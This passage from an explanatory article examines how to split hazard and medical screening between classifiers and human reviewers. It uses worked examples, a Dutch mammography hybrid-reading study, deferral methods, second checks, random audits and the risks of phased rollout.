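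"Best" needs a careful definition because the main objective, as written, counts only the hazards found. A program could get a perfect score without any human review by flagging everything. Muric and Minton also suggest counting all correct decisions, which avoids this problem.

Suppose p is the probability that an item is hazardous, and reviewers never make mistakes. If the program decides, it picks the more likely answer and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Human review removes that risk, which is greatest when p is 0.5, so people should review the items with p closest to 0.5.

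But this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, a perfect review saves the smaller of

k × p and 1 − p,

which is greatest when p = 1 / (1 + k). With the ratio of 99 from the earlier example, the most useful items to review are those with a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous. A safety organisation that sent people only the items near 50 per cent would be using them in the wrong place.

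Muric and Minton leave fallible reviewers and errors that differ in harm to future work, but the same reasoning extends to both. Suppose a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and reviewers catch 84.1 per cent of hazards and wrongly flag 15.9 per cent of harmless items. Even if reviewers' time is free, review is worthwhile only when p, the probability that an item is hazardous, is between about 0.2 and 5.1 per cent. Below that range, reviewers' false alarms do more harm than their catches prevent, so it is better to let the item through. Once p exceeds 5.1 per cent, reviewers miss enough hazards that flagging every item automatically does less harm, despite the extra false alarms.

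In Muric and Minton's simulations, each additional review helped less as people reviewed more. They also applied the method to their company's own record-matching system, which achieved an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, where 1 is the best possible score.) However, they did not have the correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the score from the system's own probabilities, which they assumed were accurate. The result shows that the method runs on real scores, but it does not test how often the system is right.

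Using two cut-offs does little to catch hidden hazards. In the worked example, the best range for human review is a score of 0.73 to 2.08, but about 77 per cent of hidden hazards score below 0.73, so the rule passes them without review. Even with perfectly accurate probabilities, an item that scores 0 has only about a 0.11 per cent chance of being hazardous, because harmless items with that score are far more common.

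### Routing by uncertainty

A program can instead report how sure it is separately from how suspicious an item looks. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a rule of this kind that Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tried on about 41,500 mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. If the program was uncertain, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its suspicion score. Otherwise, the score alone determined whether to recall the woman. The researchers chose both cut-offs using half the women and tested them on the other half.

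| | Read by radiologists | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Hybrid | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |

The alternatives did worse, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a trade summary of the study. Working alone, the program would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to match the radiologists' cancer detection. A rule that ignored certainty and sent radiologists only the highest-scoring examinations would have left them reading 91.1 per cent of the total.

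The program ranked examinations better when it was certain, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. In the certain group, its sensitivity was 85.4 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for double reading by radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group included fewer than 80 cancers, judging by the published rates, so the program could still be somewhat worse than the radiologists in that group.

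The best-performing measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the program's score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the estimated probability of cancer is 0.5 and falls as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The rule is therefore close to a pair of cut-offs on that region's score and has the same weakness, which is that no radiologist reviews a cancer if the program gives it a very low score. This happened to one early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, which screening had found but the first radiologist had also missed. The uncertainty estimate also ignored the earlier step in which the program picks out suspicious regions, so it could not reflect uncertainty about a region the program had failed to pick out.

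Under the hybrid rule, the program alone would have made 19 per cent of the recalls. Verboom points out that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the program should decide alone only on low scores with high certainty. That would add very little work, because the program's own recalls come to about 4.5 women per 1,000. Sending these cases to radiologists as well would raise the share of mammograms that radiologists read from 61.9 to about 62.4 per cent.

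Raghu and colleagues also predicted where people would err. An item that is hard for the program may be just as hard for a doctor, so sending it to a doctor may gain nothing. They trained one network to predict the program's errors and another to predict doctors' disagreements, then ranked the images by expected human error minus expected program error. The program took the top-ranked images, and the doctors shared the rest.

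Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5 per cent, and the program working alone had one of about 4 per cent. The best division of the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5 per cent. Part of the gain came from using the time saved on easy images to have several doctors grade each difficult one. The program also made no errors on the 44 per cent of images ranked as most suitable for it. Dividing the work this way requires data on where people err, which Raghu and colleagues had because many of the images had several independent grades.

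They also found that sorting by the true error rates would have done much better than sorting by predictions, so there is room to improve. But if two items look identical to the classifier, a second network given the same evidence cannot tell them apart either, so the organisation needs different evidence to find the hidden hazards.

### A second check of a different kind

Suppose the organisation adds a check that compares each item with an earlier record. The check flags 70 per cent of the hidden hazards and, independently of the classifier, 2 per cent of everything else. An item is flagged if either the check or the classifier flags it. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones.

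| Rule | Items people read (of 10,000) | Hazards found (of 100) | Hidden hazards found (of 10) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10,000 | 84 | 8.4 | 1,571 |
| Classifier alone, cut-off 1.5 | 0 | 85 | 0.7 | 661 |
| Two cut-offs, people between | about 2,150 | 89 | 2.0 | 521 |
| Classifier and second check | 0 | 91 | 7.2 | 846 |

The two-cut-off rule raises the fewest false alarms, but only the second check finds most of the hidden hazards without a person reading everything. The second check requires someone to collect the earlier records, which won't exist for some hazards, and to write separate rules for checks that fail or arrive late.

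People can also provide the second check by re-examining what a program has passed. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing liver cancer screening between radiologists and two programs. In the most successful one, radiologists re-examined images in which one program had found no lesion and images that the other had judged not to need recall. Workload fell by 54.5 per cent, specificity improved, and sensitivity was no worse within the study's margin. This design has people look for what the programs missed, but it saves work only if they don't have to recheck nearly everything.

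### Auditing what the classifier passes

A random audit of passed items is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on someone foreseeing the problem. The organisation keeps sending people a small sample of these items, chosen regardless of the classifier's score or certainty. PIC/S would already require companies to monitor a model's performance regularly once it is in use. If the chosen measures include sensitivity, a company has to examine some of the vials that the model accepted.

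An audit is a poor way to catch individual hazards. In the worked example, the classifier passes about 9,250 of every 10,000 items, including 15 hazardous ones. If people as accurate as the original reviewer check 2 per cent of the passed items, they find one missed hazard for about every 39,000 items that enter the system. They also wrongly flag more than 100 harmless items for each hazard they find.

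It is useful because it shows what the misses have in common. Hidden hazards are a tenth of all hazards in the example but about 61 per cent of the classifier's misses. An organisation that handles 200,000 items a year would find about five misses, typically three of them hidden hazards, which should be enough to start an investigation. Auditors need more evidence than the classifier had, or they may miss the same hazards.

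Somebody also has to look at the results as a whole. By doing so, Bhandari's client discovered that its risk-rating tool was failing at the packaging site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. That rule might have prevented the problem, but the client learned from the periodic review that it needed the rule.

### Objections to redesign

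People who see only difficult cases may lose their feel for ordinary ones, or start to defer to the classifier. The Dutch study can't show whether this happens, because it reused old decisions by radiologists who had read all the examinations. Cancer was about as common in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8), so radiologists would not have had to adjust to a much higher or lower rate. But the uncertain group included more women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, and nobody measured how long the radiologists would have taken. Reading 38 per cent fewer examinations may therefore save them less than 38 per cent of their time.

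Some loss of reviewers' skill is tolerable. In the two-cut-off example, their sensitivity could fall from 84 to about 62 per cent before the combined rule found fewer hazards than the classifier alone. Complete deference would be worse, because the organisation would be paying people to reproduce the classifier's answers. The organisation can reduce both risks by mixing audited items and known hazards into the reviewers' queue and hiding the classifier's score until reviewers have recorded their own judgement. The draft Annex 22 would require companies to monitor such reviewers "like any other manual process" if they had tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Bhandari considers monitoring reviewers harder than testing the model.

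Another objection is that complicated rules are harder to validate. Verboom's team tried eight measures of uncertainty, and only three let the program decide some cases alone without making the results worse. Each measure needed two cut-offs, and the more settings researchers try, the more likely one is to look good by chance. A new version of the program would also change which cases reach people, so the organisation would have to retest people and program together. These problems are a better reason to add one rule at a time, each aimed at a failure that testing has demonstrated, than to keep a simple rule that is known to miss a whole kind of hazard.

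Putting off the switch to the classifier while the rule is redesigned also harms people. Suppose a service screens 100,000 people a year and the hazards are those in the worked example. With a cut-off of 1.0, the classifier raises as many false alarms as the human reviewer but finds about 54 more hazards, so a year of redesign means about 54 more misses than switching at once. But switching at once would find about 122 more ordinary hazards and miss about 68 more hidden ones, so some people would be worse off than under human review. If the hidden hazards are deadlier, total harm could rise even though misses fall.

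At a cut-off of 1.5, the case for hurrying is much weaker because the classifier finds only about five more hazards a year than people do. Its main benefit is 9,100 fewer false alarms.

The service may be able to switch in phases. It could let the classifier decide only the cases where it has done well, as in the eye-disease study, and keep people on the rest while it develops a second check. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, which uses a cost model, also supports a phased approach. It found that full automation might detect more cancers but at higher cost, and that radiologists working with AI offered the best balance. Phasing helps with hidden hazards only if the service can tell in advance which cases might contain one. If it can't, people need to keep reading every case until the second check is ready.
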